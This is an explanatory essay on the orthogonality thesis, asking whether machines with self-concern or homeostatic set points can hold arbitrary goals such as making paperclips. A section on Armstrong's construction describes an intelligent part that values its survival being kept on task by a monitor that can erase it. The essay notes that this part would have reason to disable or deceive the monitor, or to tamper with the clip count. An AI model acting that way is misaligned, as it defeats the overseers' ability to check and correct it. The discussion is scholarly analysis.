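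The exponents also affect how needs compete. Keramati and Gutkin choose them so that a strong need lowers the reward for satisfying an unrelated one, and remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. This already happens to some extent with n = m = 2. Twenty free clips would earn the robot a reward of 20 when its battery was at the set point, but only 10.6 when the battery was empty. The clips matter less while the battery is low, but they don't become a means of charging it. That may be a reasonable way to understand the claim that a self-maintaining system organizes its other pursuits around its survival.

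### Goals without a stopping point

A robot with a set point of 100 clips differs from the paperclip maximizer that people worry about, because 100 clips are enough for it and a 101st acts as a punishment. Some goals in discussions of orthogonality have no such limit, which raises the question of whether a regulating system could have them.

A designer could choose a set point that the robot will never reach, such as a million clips. With equal weights, making 20 clips then earns about 20, while recharging from 60 to 80 earns about 0.0002, because the battery hardly affects such a large distance. A robot that looked only one action ahead would run its battery flat. One that planned further would recharge, but almost entirely because it can't make clips with a flat battery. This is survival as an instrumental goal, as Bostrom describes it. A designer who needed the robot to value survival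 for its own sake would have to weight the battery far more heavily.

A designer can also add a reward that doesn't depend on the drive. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for foods high in fat, sugar or salt, and the simulated eater ends up well above its set point. They treat this as a malfunction, but a designer could deliberately do the same for paperclips. With a bonus of 30 for every 20 clips, the original robot would gain at least 9.4 from another batch, however many it already had. It would still need a heavier weight on the battery, or some foresight, to avoid running flat. But the example supports the other half of the reply, that a machine can regulate some variables and also value something it doesn't regulate.

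Physics also makes some needs easier to build than others. Laurencon and colleagues point out that in the 2014 model, the agent's internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent could reach its set points once and then do nothing forever. In their own version, the internal state changes continuously, as it does in real bodies. A battery runs down by itself, but a pile of paperclips stays where it is, so a designer who wanted a recurring need for clips would have to arrange for somebody to take them away.

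### Needs that have nothing to do with a body

Keramati and Gutkin associate the regulation of bodily needs with the hypothalamus, which responds to hormones such as ghrelin, which signals hunger. They associate learning from reward with a separate circuit linking the cortex and basal ganglia. An AI built on this plan could learn a lot on its own, but programmers would have to write the part that does the hypothalamus's job, because experience can teach a learner how to get relief only if something already counts as relief. Instead of hunger, the programmers could have the AI regulate almost anything they knew how to measure.

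Human beings may already regulate non-bodily variables. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form new set points as they learn, for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and try to keep these in balance along with hunger and thirst. This is a proposal in an opinion article, though it would explain why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain. It supports the reply by implying that even organisms can have needs with no direct connection to metabolism. But if learners form their own set points, a designer who chooses an AI's initial set points may not determine which ones it ends up with.

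*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies homeostasis to AI agents that have no bodies. In these agents, a language model works through a long task, using tools and reading the results. After hundreds of steps, such an agent often drifts from its original instructions. For example, an agent asked to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models might gradually turn to comparing ways of wording prompts. The proposed remedy borrows from Ashby, but the essential variables are "task objectives rather than physiological quantities".

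The design has a fast loop and a slow one. In a programming task, the fast loop shows the model the original specification again every 20 to 50 steps, along with a list of what it has finished, what remains and what is failing. If the same requirements are still failing after several checks, the slow loop either reformulates the goal or requests human input.

Wang and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and report no experiments, but it shows how naturally engineers can treat a task as the regulated variable, as physiologists treat blood sugar. It differs from the bodily case in two ways. First, nothing happens to the agent if the program never works. Second, the slow loop can change the goal itself, so the designer's choice is safe only if the agent can tell a good reason for revising a goal from drift. For research agents, Wang and colleagues therefore require evidence and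 explicit confirmation before a revised question replaces the original.

### Building an agent for almost any goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for orthogonality by describing how someone could build an intelligent agent with a given goal. He makes exceptions much like Bostrom's, for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. For all other goals, he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that building such an agent must fail.

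One of Armstrong's arguments begins with AIXI, an idealized agent that is in theory the best possible at maximizing any reward signal. It can't exist, because no computer could run it. But suppose an agent like that had a certain goal and designed a machine to pursue that goal in the real world. The best machine it could design would be an intelligent agent with the same goal. Armstrong says that anyone who denies this must hold that every attempt to design such an agent would fail, even if a whole society with huge resources worked on it for a million years.

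Armstrong uses "intelligence" in much the same sense as Bostrom, so this argument won't persuade Sims. Another of Armstrong's constructions is more useful here because it starts with an agent that cares about its survival above everything else.

A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, from filling in forms to solving equations. Armstrong suggests building a machine that contains both the one threatened and the one making the threat. One part is intelligent and values its own preservation most. The other part, a monitor that can be quite simple, measures progress toward whatever goal the designer has chosen and punishes or erases the intelligent part if there is too little. The machine as a whole can then be made to work toward any goal that the monitor can measure.

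Even if survival were a genuine agent's only final goal, as Bruiger holds, a designer could still get the agent to make paperclips by deciding what it had to do to survive. This should trouble anyone who finds Bruiger's view reassuring. But the construction doesn't show that the agent could have paperclips as a *final* goal, since the intelligent part makes them only to avoid erasure. Armstrong thinks an agent anything like a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, which is possible but is a guess about humanlike agents only.

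The arrangement also gives the intelligent part a strong reason to disable or deceive the monitor. Armstrong discusses a similar scheme, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a more intelligent one, and accepts that the scheme would fail if the supervised AI could trick any such committee. The clip-regulating robot has less reason to rebel, because a shortage of clips is one of the things that drives it, but tampering with the count might still be easier than making the clips.

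### Essential variables and concern

The first robot's stock of clips isn't an essential variable in Ashby's sense, however heavily the drive formula weights it, because the robot runs well with no clips. But suppose the designer adds a monitor that wipes the robot's memory if the stock falls below 20. The robot now has to keep at least 20 clips to survive, much as it has to keep its battery charged. Designers can't remove the robot's need for power, but they can add other conditions for its survival.

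Ashby's theorem and the 2014 proof therefore leave little doubt that any measurable variable can be regulated. But the reply also depends on the machine being concerned about the variable it regulates, and neither proof supports this. A room thermostat also fits the drive formula, since turning on the heating reduces its drive. If fitting the formula were enough for concern, the thermostat would be concerned about the room.

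Sims's definition of self-concern is more demanding, because it refers to the system's own self-maintenance. The robot's regulation of its battery seems to meet this definition, but its regulation of clips doesn't unless the memory-wiping circuit is there. A defender of the reply could say that the objection requires only that the robot be concerned about itself, which it is because of its battery, and that it values clips as well. Or the defender could rely on the circuit, which makes the clips affect whether the robot survives. Critics who think that a set point chosen by someone else can't be the machine's own concern will reject both answers, since their criticism applies to the battery too.

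## The rejoinder that a chosen set point is not the machine's own concern

According to the reply, a designer can choose a machine's set points once the machine has self-concern. Critics who reject set points chosen by somebody else think that this choice removes the self-concern, so the reply no longer addresses the original question.

### The torpedo without a pilot

The criticism goes back to Hans Jonas, who wrote an essay against cybernetics in the 1950s and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He was answering Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who had argued in 1943 that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to steer toward a goal. One of their examples was a torpedo that homes in on its target.

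Suppose a man sits inside a torpedo and steers it toward a ship, watching the ship and correcting the rudder whenever he drifts off course. If a regulator replaces him, picking up the noise of the ship's engines and making the same corrections, the torpedo may follow exactly the same path, and an observer on the shore couldn't tell the two apart. Jonas held that the purpose of sinking the ship now belongs entirely to the people who launched the torpedo, and that the regulator serves this purpose but has none of its own.

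Jonas argues that the regulator lacks need. A torpedo exists whether it is under way or lying in a rack, whereas an organism has to stay active to exist. Feedback may explain how a fox tracks a rabbit, but the fox hunts because it is hungry, and nothing in the idea of feedback corresponds to hunger.

This counts against the clip-making robot even where it looked most like an organism. If its battery runs flat, the robot can sit idle for a month and carry on once somebody plugs it in, so Jonas could deny that it needs its charge the way a fox needs food. The circuit that wipes the robot's memory when the clips run low does more damage, but only because a designer connected a counter to an eraser. If somebody cut the wire, the robot could do without clips. No such change would let the fox do without food, because its body is built from what it eats.

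The argument is more convincing for torpedoes than for every possible machine. A robot could have parts that decayed within hours unless it kept finding the right materials and rebuilding them. Such a robot would not exist equally well running or at rest. Jonas showed that feedback alone does not give a machine needs, which leaves open what else is required.

### Why a motivation module does not help

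The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo took up Jonas's argument in a 2003 paper on robots inspired by organisms. He argued that an animal generates purposes, while a robot merely has purposes that its designer imposed by linking some condition of the machine to some way of behaving. An obvious response is to put the source of the goals inside the robot. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, built a simulated agent of this kind to show what is wrong with the approach.

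The agent moves left and right along a line while a shape falls toward it. If an external signal is 0, the agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds, and if the signal is 1, it should do the reverse. The agents' controllers came from artificial evolution, a procedure that repeatedly scores a population of candidates and breeds from the best. The most successful agents could do either task on demand, with success rates above 85 per cent.

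Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the external signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons. The circuit oscillates as long as the agent sees nothing. When a shape comes into view, the circuit settles at a high or a low value, depending on where it is in its cycle, and this value determines which shape the agent catches. The agent now catches a circle on some occasions and avoids it on others. Its choice depends partly on its internal state and partly on its surroundings. An observer might well call the agent capricious, and in a loose sense it sets its own goals.

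The two-neuron circuit could just as well be in another room, sending its instructions by remote control. According to Di Paolo and Iizuka, a module has merely taken over from the human controller in directing the rest of the system. They expect more sophisticated versions to have the same fault, even when the module is harder to pick out, and they say the same about "value systems" and modules labeled "Motivation". They also reject theories in which an animal obeys internal drives, because the animal is still obeying even if the module is inside it.

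If they are right, the drive formula from homeostatic reinforcement learning can't give a machine self-concern. The clip robot's set points are numbers stored in one place, and the rest of the machine acts to meet them. Somebody could change the clip target from 100 to 50 over a radio link without altering anything else.

The remote-control test needs care. If a person's hypothalamus were in another room, exchanging signals with the body by radio, that wouldn't show that the hunger belonged to somebody else. A better test is whether the parts depend on one another. A hypothalamus soon dies without the blood that the rest of the body supplies, and the body soon malfunctions without the hypothalamus. The two-neuron circuit, however, would go on oscillating if the agent around it disappeared.

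Di Paolo and Iizuka build this dependence into their definition of an autonomous system. Its two main conditions are that every process in the system relies on at least one of the others, and that each process is precarious, meaning it would run down if cut off from the rest. A self-sustaining cycle of chemical reactions meets at least the first condition, since each reaction needs what another produces. A system that cannot regenerate itself, and whose identity comes entirely from a designer, can follow only the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance".

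### What would make a norm the system's own

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned ideas of this kind into design principles in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). One, constitutive autonomy, requires a system to generate its own identity as a system. Another, adaptivity, requires it to regulate its interactions with its environment in relation to the limits of its viability. The clip robot does something like this when it recharges before its battery runs out. But it doesn't produce itself, so it is only keeping within limits that came from its manufacturer.

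Constitutive autonomy is difficult to achieve even in a simulation. Froese and Di Paolo concluded that a model they examined did not fully meet the criteria, but they thought it showed that artificial evolution could become a useful way to produce models that do.

Jaeger's version of the criticism is more sweeping. Jaeger includes the ability to define and adjust one's own goals in the definition of general intelligence. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and no one told it to pursue that goal. An algorithm may choose among tasks without human intervention, but it still acts on behalf of whoever supplied the instructions, the objective and the data. Jaeger thinks the scale of modern training merely hides this. A language model trained on an enormous body of text is still completing phrases, a task its programmers gave it.

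This argument relies heavily on where a goal came from, which seems too simple. People get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and arguably the rest from natural selection. If an outside origin were enough to make a goal somebody else's, hardly anyone would have goals of their own. Jaeger needs to add that organisms now relate to their goals differently than machines do, wherever the goals came from, and the appeal to self-production is meant to supply that difference.

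López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all look stable, and that an observer can identify a preferred state for each. If we ascribed agency on that basis, we could not distinguish a norm that the system generates from a function that a user has assigned to it. A part of a cell has a function because it helps maintain the cell, which in turn enables that part to keep working. Keeping a room warm, by contrast, does not help maintain the thermostat.

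On this account, an intrinsic norm (a standard of success or failure that arises from the system's own organization) requires the system to have a certain circular structure now, whether or not someone designed it. López-Díaz and Gershenson are also more cautious than Jaeger about machines. They treat the source of a system's purposes as one sign of agency among several and say that it can't, alone, separate every organism from every possible machine. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

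### The light-seeking robots

Di Paolo had already tried to link a robot's inner condition more closely to its behavior. In an older experiment by the psychologist James Taylor, a person gradually learned to get about in spectacles that distorted the visual field. Partly in response, Di Paolo's 2000 paper *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* tested whether a simulated robot could recover from a similar disturbance it had not met before.

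The robot's task was to approach a series of lights. A small neural network controlled it. Each neuron's connections changed only when its firing rate went outside set limits, and they kept changing until the rate returned within them. Ashby's Homeostat worked in much the same way. The firing limits play the part of essential variables, but when a neuron goes outside them, the only effect on the robot is that its wiring changes.

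Artificial evolution then produced controllers that reached the lights and kept their neurons within their limits, by scoring candidates on both. The controllers had normal vision throughout this process.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robots could no longer seek light, because a light on the left now registered as if it were on the right. In most cases, the swap also pushed neurons outside their limits, so the connections started to change. The robots did approach the lights again, but only "after long periods of maladaptation". They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo drastically changed the strength of their motors or sensors.

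This result is impressive because the robots had no instructions for dealing with swapped sensors, and evolution had never selected for that ability. The rule that changed the connections contained no information about lights, and each neuron responded only to its own firing rate.

The changes stop as soon as the neurons are back within their limits, and a robot could in principle reach that condition while driving in circles in the dark. They restored light-seeking because of how the robots had evolved. Di Paolo had selected robots that reached lights and had stable neurons, and in some of them the two had become connected, so that the neurons could stabilize only when the robot was approaching a light. In those robots, anything that disrupted light-seeking also disrupted the neurons, and the changes continued until light-seeking returned.

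The connection was therefore contingent. The selection procedure encouraged it but did not guarantee it, and Di Paolo and Iizuka later wrote that "some of the agents" had it. Without it, a robot might lose its way while all its neurons stayed within their limits, so nothing would prompt the network to change. Or the neurons might return within their limits while the robot was still lost. Nothing about the firing limits favored light, either. A designer who scored robots for avoiding lights might have used the same neurons and the same rule of change to produce robots that were stable only in the dark.

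The arbitrariness is easier to see in a later model by Iizuka and Di Paolo. The robot can choose between two kinds of light, A and B, and each of its neurons has two permitted ranges of firing rate, one low and one high. Selection favors robots that keep each neuron in one range while approaching light A and in the other while approaching light B. To avoid building in a bias, they assigned the ranges to the lights at random at the start of each evolutionary run, so chance determined whether a neuron's low range went with light A or light B.

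Other researchers have gone further and made the disturbance itself part of the specification. Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), evolved agents with only three neurons and swapped their sensors every 250 seconds throughout a simulated life of 15,000 seconds. They scored the agents as follows:

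| Vision | Part of life | What raised the score | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All of it | Reaching the light with stable neurons | One third |
| Swapped | First half | Failing to reach the light, with unstable neurons | One third |
| Swapped | Second half | Reaching the light with stable neurons | One third |

The best agent did what the scores rewarded. After the first sensor swap, it mostly turned on the spot. Its light-seeking with swapped sensors then improved steadily over about the first 10,000 seconds, while its performance with normal vision remained good. Unlike Di Paolo's robots, this agent came from a population evolved with rewards for adapting. Santos and colleagues had also rewarded it for becoming internally unstable beforehand. If inner instability were the machine's own concern, it would be strange that researchers could produce it on schedule by rewarding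 it.

Di Paolo did not claim that his robots had overcome the problem. He and Iizuka describe the two-light robot as "not yet fully autonomous", and say that neither it nor the shape-catching agent comes close to the autonomy they have in mind. They still consider such models useful, because a model can help to explain something without being an instance of it. Their follow-up, *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* (2008), aims, according to its subtitle, to improve "the link between internal and behavioural stability", so they evidently thought the original link needed work. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo returned to these models while asking what could make a robot's engagement with the world meaningful for the robot, and considered whether habits might have an identity of their own.

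### A dilemma for the reply

The critics' case leaves a defender of the reply with two options. The defender can say that designers choose the set points directly, as somebody might type "100" into the clip robot. By Jonas's and Di Paolo's standard, such a machine lacks self-concern, so even if it pursues paperclips very well, we can't learn from it what a machine with self-concern could pursue. Or the defender can describe a machine whose norms are its own, but then those norms arise from the way the machine produces and maintains itself, and designers don't choose them directly.

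The strength of the criticism of directly chosen set points depends on what the objection meant by self-concern. Sims suggests that engineers could give robots some self-concern by using materials that sense damage. Someone who accepts this can hardly complain that the robot's designers chose the materials. The charge of changing the subject is therefore strongest when it comes from someone who holds Jonas's more demanding view that self-concern requires a being that exists only through its own activity.

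That view is reasonable, and the light-seeking robots support it to some extent. They had internal limits, responded when they exceeded them, and recovered useful behavior as a result. It still seems natural to say that Di Paolo wanted them to find the lights and that the robots had no stake in it. But anyone who adopts the demanding standard has to apply it consistently. Soft materials and a well-guarded battery will not meet it either, so the objection then concerns a kind of machine that nobody in this debate has shown how to build.

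Di Paolo and Iizuka don't rule out such a machine. They reject the suspicion that a designed system is by definition not autonomous. In their view, the designer's job is to set up the right conditions, including the material and the organization, for a system to constitute itself. They add that the system need not be a complete artificial organism, since they expect that other kinds of self-sustaining processes could also give rise to values.

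### Indirect control

A designer who can't install a goal may still have a lot of influence. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002) in which a robot had to find a target it couldn't see from a distance. A light stood beside the target in half the cases and far from it in the rest. A clever robot could go to the light on its first attempt, find out which case it was in, and use the light as a guide afterward.

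When the experimenters rewarded only finding the target, no such robot evolved. The population settled on a fixed habit, such as always turning left, which succeeded half the time. On average the light gave no information about where the target was, so ignoring it was the safest policy. The experimenters then gave a bonus for approaching the light during the early generations and withdrew it later. By then all the robots went to the light first, and from that starting point evolution produced robots that learned to use it.

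By Di Paolo's standard, these robots' goals still belonged to the experimenters. But the case shows how much designers can achieve without specifying a solution, by changing what a population encounters and when. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that more sophisticated behavior may need more, though less direct, intervention by designers.

This influence is limited if the system really does generate its own norms, because it may go on developing after the designer has finished. López-Díaz and Gershenson use "open-endedness" for a system's ability to rebuild the norms that define its future viability. No choice of initial conditions could be guaranteed to control such a system. Jaeger also points out that an organism, acting on its own behalf, can refuse to act. The option to refuse should worry someone who hopes to give an AI a harmless goal and leave it to get on with the work.

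### Why less control need not mean fewer goals

However, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not how much control designers have. Parents can't make a child love stamp collecting, yet some children grow up to love it. Similarly, even if nobody can directly choose a certain goal for an agent, it doesn't follow that no agent could have it.

The critics would need a further premise to get from lost control to a narrow range of goals. One candidate is that everything a self-producing system values must serve its self-production. Some of what they say counts against that premise. Di Paolo and Iizuka write that metabolism makes possible some forms of value and self-determination that it does not fully determine. They also describe somebody who puts down a page, looks aimlessly around the desk, hears a car horn outside, glances out of the window and decides to work in the garden.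 The horn had no connection with gardening or survival. They offer this as an example of how an autonomous agent acquires new goals, and it suggests that such agents could end up with a wide and rather haphazard range of goals.

They do regard one sort of goal as a defect. Normal behavior ends when it succeeds or the agent gives up, and they call behavior that never ends compulsive and possibly pathological. An unlimited desire for paperclips would presumably qualify. But their example is a moth at a candle flame, and a moth is alive, so by their definition it is autonomous. Calling a goal pathological doesn't show that a system with self-concern couldn't have it.

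The rejoinder weakens one argument for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong challenged opponents of the thesis to explain why every attempt to build an agent with a given goal would fail. They can now answer, at least for genuine agents, that any goal the builders put in would be the builders' own and not the machine's.

Armstrong could answer that the builders can search for an agent with the goal they want instead of installing that goal. Suppose they learn to set up conditions in which self-producing, intelligent agents form, each with its own norms, and that one in a thousand comes to value paperclips for their own sake. After 693 attempts, the builders have an even chance of having produced at least one such agent. They can keep it and take the others apart. Its norms arose from its own organization before the builders selected it, so being selected for those norms doesn't make them any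 less its own.

The search would be slow, and the builders would have to recognize what an agent really values, which may be very hard. It would also fail completely if the right figure were zero in a thousand. But then something about self-concern would have to rule out paperclips as a final goal, and the critics' argument about who chose the set point gives no reason to think that anything does.

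## The view that self-concern gives rise to further goals of its own

Many people who trace values back to self-maintenance don't think all values are about staying alive. In their view, things matter to a system that has to keep itself going, and other things can then come to matter to it for reasons that its survival doesn't explain. They share most of Bruiger's premises but reject the conclusion that survival is the only final goal. If they are right, genuine agents could have a wide range of goals, though designers might have only partial control over which ones.

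### Values beyond metabolism

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious process that sustains itself and generates an identity. Their description of this process is similar to Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition of an autonomous system. A cell's metabolism is the clearest example, but the definition doesn't mention metabolism, so other processes could generate values too.

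Di Paolo and colleagues reject the idea that values are rules stored in an animal's genes. Suppose a mutation changed the stored rule "food is good" to "poison is good". If values were only stored rules, poison would now be good for the animal even while killing it. They find this absurd. A mutation could make poison good for an animal only by changing the animal so that it thrived on poison. Similarly, a patient who takes growing doses of a drug can become so dependent on it that they would die without a dose that would kill most people.

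This seems to mean that designers can't change what is good for a system just by typing in a number. They have to change what kind of system it is. For example, giving the clip robot a battery set point of 2 wouldn't make a nearly flat battery good for it.

However, what is good for an animal may differ from what it pursues. The mutant would seek out and eat poison, and it would be odd to deny that eating poison was one of its goals. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents pursue for its own sake, whether or not it does them any good. So even if nobody can make poison good for an animal by rewriting a rule, someone might still be able to make an animal that wants poison, though it wouldn't live long.

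### How a habit can have standards of its own

Habits are probably the easiest place to look for a second source of value. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a river that deepens its bed as it flows, so that the bed channels the water better. Acting on a habit strengthens the nerve connections and other supports that make the action easier next time.

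Suppose a woman's habit of practicing the violin loses a tenth of its strength every day and gains 1 unit on each day that she practices. If she practices daily, the strength settles at 10, where the gain and the loss balance. Suppose also that she feels drawn to practice only while the strength is at least 5. She can then miss six days and still want to practice, because the strength has fallen only to 5.3. After a seventh missed day it is 4.8, so she no longer feels drawn to practice and the habit dies out.

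So the habit has something like a viability range, and a week of camping takes it outside that range without endangering her body. The week went badly by the habit's standard, even if it was very good for her health. The same would be true of smoking or making paperclips, because a habit needs repetition to survive and people can repeat almost anything.

Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit resembles a parasite more than a proper subject. An identity appears only when many habits form a web in which acting on one can help or harm the rest. If the woman gives up the violin, she may also lose her Thursday quartet and the friends she sees there. The web as a whole can do well or badly, and Barandiaran and Rama think this gives it norms that the body's metabolism supports but does not supply.

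Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult hides a toy in place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy in place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant searches in A. The error is more common after more rounds at A, and less common if the infant can search standing instead of sitting. They see a conflict between the goal of getting the toy and the habit of reaching toward A, a habit whose only goal is to repeat itself.

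The second of these may not really be a goal of the infant's. Infants look at the people around them more just after a failed search, which suggests that the result surprised them. They seem to judge the reach by whether it got them the toy. The experiment is better evidence that habits persist on their own than that agents care about whatever their habits preserve.

An example involving an adult is more convincing. Barandiaran and Rama describe a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favorite vintage glass. The guest looks for the drink in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, then searches the kitchen for the glass. Almost any drink would have quenched the guest's thirst, but ginger ale also brings comfort and nostalgia, and the guest thinks of it as part of who they are.

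Barandiaran and Rama call the arrangement of such goals a heterarchy, a network with no strict ranking. For simplicity, though, they mostly treat it as a hierarchy with self-maintenance at the top. By self-maintenance they mean maintaining the whole web of behavior, not the survival of the body, so their view differs from Bruiger's, in which every other goal is a means to survival. They also write that habits "both contribute-to and define" this top goal. Drinking ginger ale can be part of keeping up a certain way of life, just as playing the slow movement is part of playing a symphony.

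If this is right, self-maintenance hardly restricts an agent's goals, because what the agent must do to maintain itself depends on what it already does. An agent whose habits all centered on paperclips would maintain itself partly by making them.

### A robot with changing preferences

Iizuka and Di Paolo built a robot that can approach either of two kinds of light. They built it to study preferences, such as a liking for spicy food, that seem to come partly from inside the agent and partly from outside. The robot is a simple example of how an agent might settle on a goal that nobody picked for it.

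Di Paolo and Iizuka tested one robot with both lights 100 times in a row, in random positions. It went to light B about 25 times running, then to light A about 35 times, then changed again. It always chose one light, and never stopped between the two or wandered off.

To test how firm these choices were, they copied the robot's state at several moments in the sequence and reran the next choice with the lights in many other positions. At some moments the robot went to B almost wherever the lights were, even if A was straight ahead and B was out of sight. At others its choice depended on the positions. They also swapped the lights while the robot was on its way to A. If the robot was still far off, it turned and followed A to its new position, but if it was already close to B's new position, it went to B.

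The program doesn't specify which light the robot will prefer on its fortieth trial. Its designers decided only that it would choose between these two. They did fix the neurons' firing ranges in advance, but Di Paolo and Iizuka would prefer these to form through the robot's own history. That would further reduce the designers' control, but the robot's preference still wouldn't be based on survival, since the robot doesn't feed on either light.

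### Play and social life

Play can give something a value that has no basis in the body's needs. When children decide that the floor is lava, a child who steps on the carpet loses, although the carpet is harmless. A minute later they can drop the rule and invent another. Di Paolo and colleagues speculate that people learn through play to change the meaning of a situation, and that this helps them develop another self besides the metabolic one. Adults do something similar when they diet or put up with the pain of a yoga class. They set an aim for the body almost from outside, which Di Paolo and colleagues think is possible only because people grow up with language and social norms.

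Social encounters may even sustain themselves. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argue in *Participatory Sense-Making* that interaction between people can become autonomous to some degree. For example, two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side as each other. Each wants to get past, but their attempts to do so keep them both there. If longer-lasting patterns, such as an exchange of gifts that neither side enjoys, work in the same way, people can be subject to standards that come neither from their bodies nor from their private habits.

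This leaves the content of an agent's goals very open, but its designer can't choose them entirely. Someone who built a machine to form goals through habit, play and company could choose its body, its first habits and its companions, but would then have to wait to see what goals it formed. Di Paolo and colleagues also ask what happens when a newer value conflicts with metabolism, as it does when somebody's habit is killing them, and they describe the question as far from settled.

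### Is survival too thin a basis for values?

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, doubts that this approach can explain the variety of values at all. Barrett argues that norms based on viability only rule things out. By Ashby's figures, for example, blood glucose levels of 0.10 and 0.12 per cent are both well within the limits, so survival gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Likewise, on this view, a dull evening and a wonderful one are equally good if both leave a person alive and well. An organism also could not aim to become better than it is. It would only try to get back within its limits, and any improvement along the way would happen by luck.

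One possible answer is that viability comes in degrees. Di Paolo and colleagues define value by the *extent* to which something affects a process, and an adaptive system responds to a dangerous trend before reaching the limit of viability. This answer helps when an animal is near the edges of its viable range, but much less when it is warm, fed and safe.

Another answer is to count more processes, such as the violinist's playing and her friendships. She can then prefer an evening of quartets to an equally safe evening at home because it keeps up both. Barrett considers a version of this answer and agrees that it makes the theory considerably richer. But each added process only adds another set of limits. Two evenings that both maintain her habits would still count as equally good, even if she loved one and was bored by the other.

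Barandiaran and Rama's account could support a better answer, because the goals they describe mostly attract. They picture a goal as a valley that draws a rolling ball toward it, and a prohibition as a hill that turns the ball away. An attraction can favor one safe way to spend an evening over another. It can also persist after success becomes impossible, as when a young musician keeps training to play in a concert hall that has been demolished. It is less clear that such attractions come from self-maintenance. The student who must choose between the cello and botany has not yet built a life around either, so she has little to maintain that could decide between them.

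This dispute makes little difference to the orthogonality thesis. If Barrett is right, the need to stay viable doesn't favor any one of the countless ways of doing so, so an agent's preferences among them must come from some other source and could be for almost anything. The enactive writers hold that habits and similar processes supply these preferences, but habits can also form around almost anything.

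### Inherent values and acquired preferences

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Weber and Varela that values begin in autopoiesis, but rejects the application of the orthogonality thesis to real AI. Natural selection has given organisms "vicarious selectors", mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Such a selector is a proxy for survival and is sometimes wrong, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet.

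Humans also have more abstract selectors, such as beliefs and social norms. People can imagine several futures and consciously adopt one as a goal, which Heylighen calls autotely. He still regards the chosen goal as a specific form of the underlying drive to survive, grow and reproduce. But if people choose using stand-ins, they can choose goals that don't serve that drive. For example, a sense of fairness may have helped our ancestors live together, but it can also lead someone to go on hunger strike.

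Heylighen thinks large language models have no such drive. They produce answers rather than themselves, and they do nothing to keep their data centers powered. They do consistently favor some answers over others, because of the texts they learned from and the feedback people gave them during training. Heylighen calls these tendencies "acquired preferences", as opposed to inherent values.

Heylighen also calls these language models remarkably intelligent, so he would presumably reject the first step of the objection from self-concern, that genuine intelligence requires goals of one's own. His argument against orthogonality is that an intelligent agent needs values of some kind to know what to ignore. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. No agent could check them all, and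 Heylighen thinks values act as filters that pick out the few worth considering. Language models picked up their filters from human writing, along with human values. He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production will suggest using people as raw material.

The argument about search is sound, but it applies equally to every goal. A chess program also has to ignore nearly all possible sequences of moves, and its shortcuts are about chess and contain no humane values. An agent that had learned what usually leads to more paperclips would have shortcuts too. A model's acquired preferences also depend on which texts and feedback its developers use. Heylighen gives a reason to expect decent values from one way of training, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible across all designs.

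Heylighen also argues that organisms are flexible because they have many partly conflicting values, so a concern that lost out earlier can take over when circumstances change. For example, a hungry animal approaching food will flee if it hears a twig snap. An agent obsessed with a single goal would lack this flexibility. That may be a good reason to doubt that an organism-like agent would care only about paperclips, but not to doubt that such an agent could care about paperclips among other things.

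### Vulnerable machines with empathy

Some researchers hope that machines with something at stake would have good values. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals they are. They want an intelligent machine to have its own goal of self-preservation, ranked above its other goals. Like Sims, they suggest soft materials that sense damage, so that the robot could act to repair a cut in its skin. They expect that the basic goals of such a robot "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" (quoted in Science News, *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*).

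However, Man and Damasio don't rely on this process of discovery to make the robot safe. They suggest that the robot would not be dangerous if, for example, it also had empathy. Their two rules for robots are to feel good and to feel empathy, and they expect a robot to behave ethically because of an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of others.

It helps to spell out what such a link would have to contain. Suppose a robot tries to reduce a total made up of its own discomfort plus *w* times the discomfort of a person called Anna. Recharging would reduce its own discomfort by 10. Helping Anna would reduce hers by 20 but increase the robot's by 5. Recharging therefore gains it 10, while helping gains it

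20*w* − 5

The robot helps only if *w* is more than 0.75. If *w* is 0, it is indifferent to her. If *w* is −1, it takes comfort in her distress, and it would accept 5 units of discomfort to make her 20 units worse off, for a net gain of 15. A negative link is just as obligatory as a positive one. Man and Damasio obviously have a positive link in mind, but they describe empathy as the ability to know others' feelings, and a torturer can know them very well.

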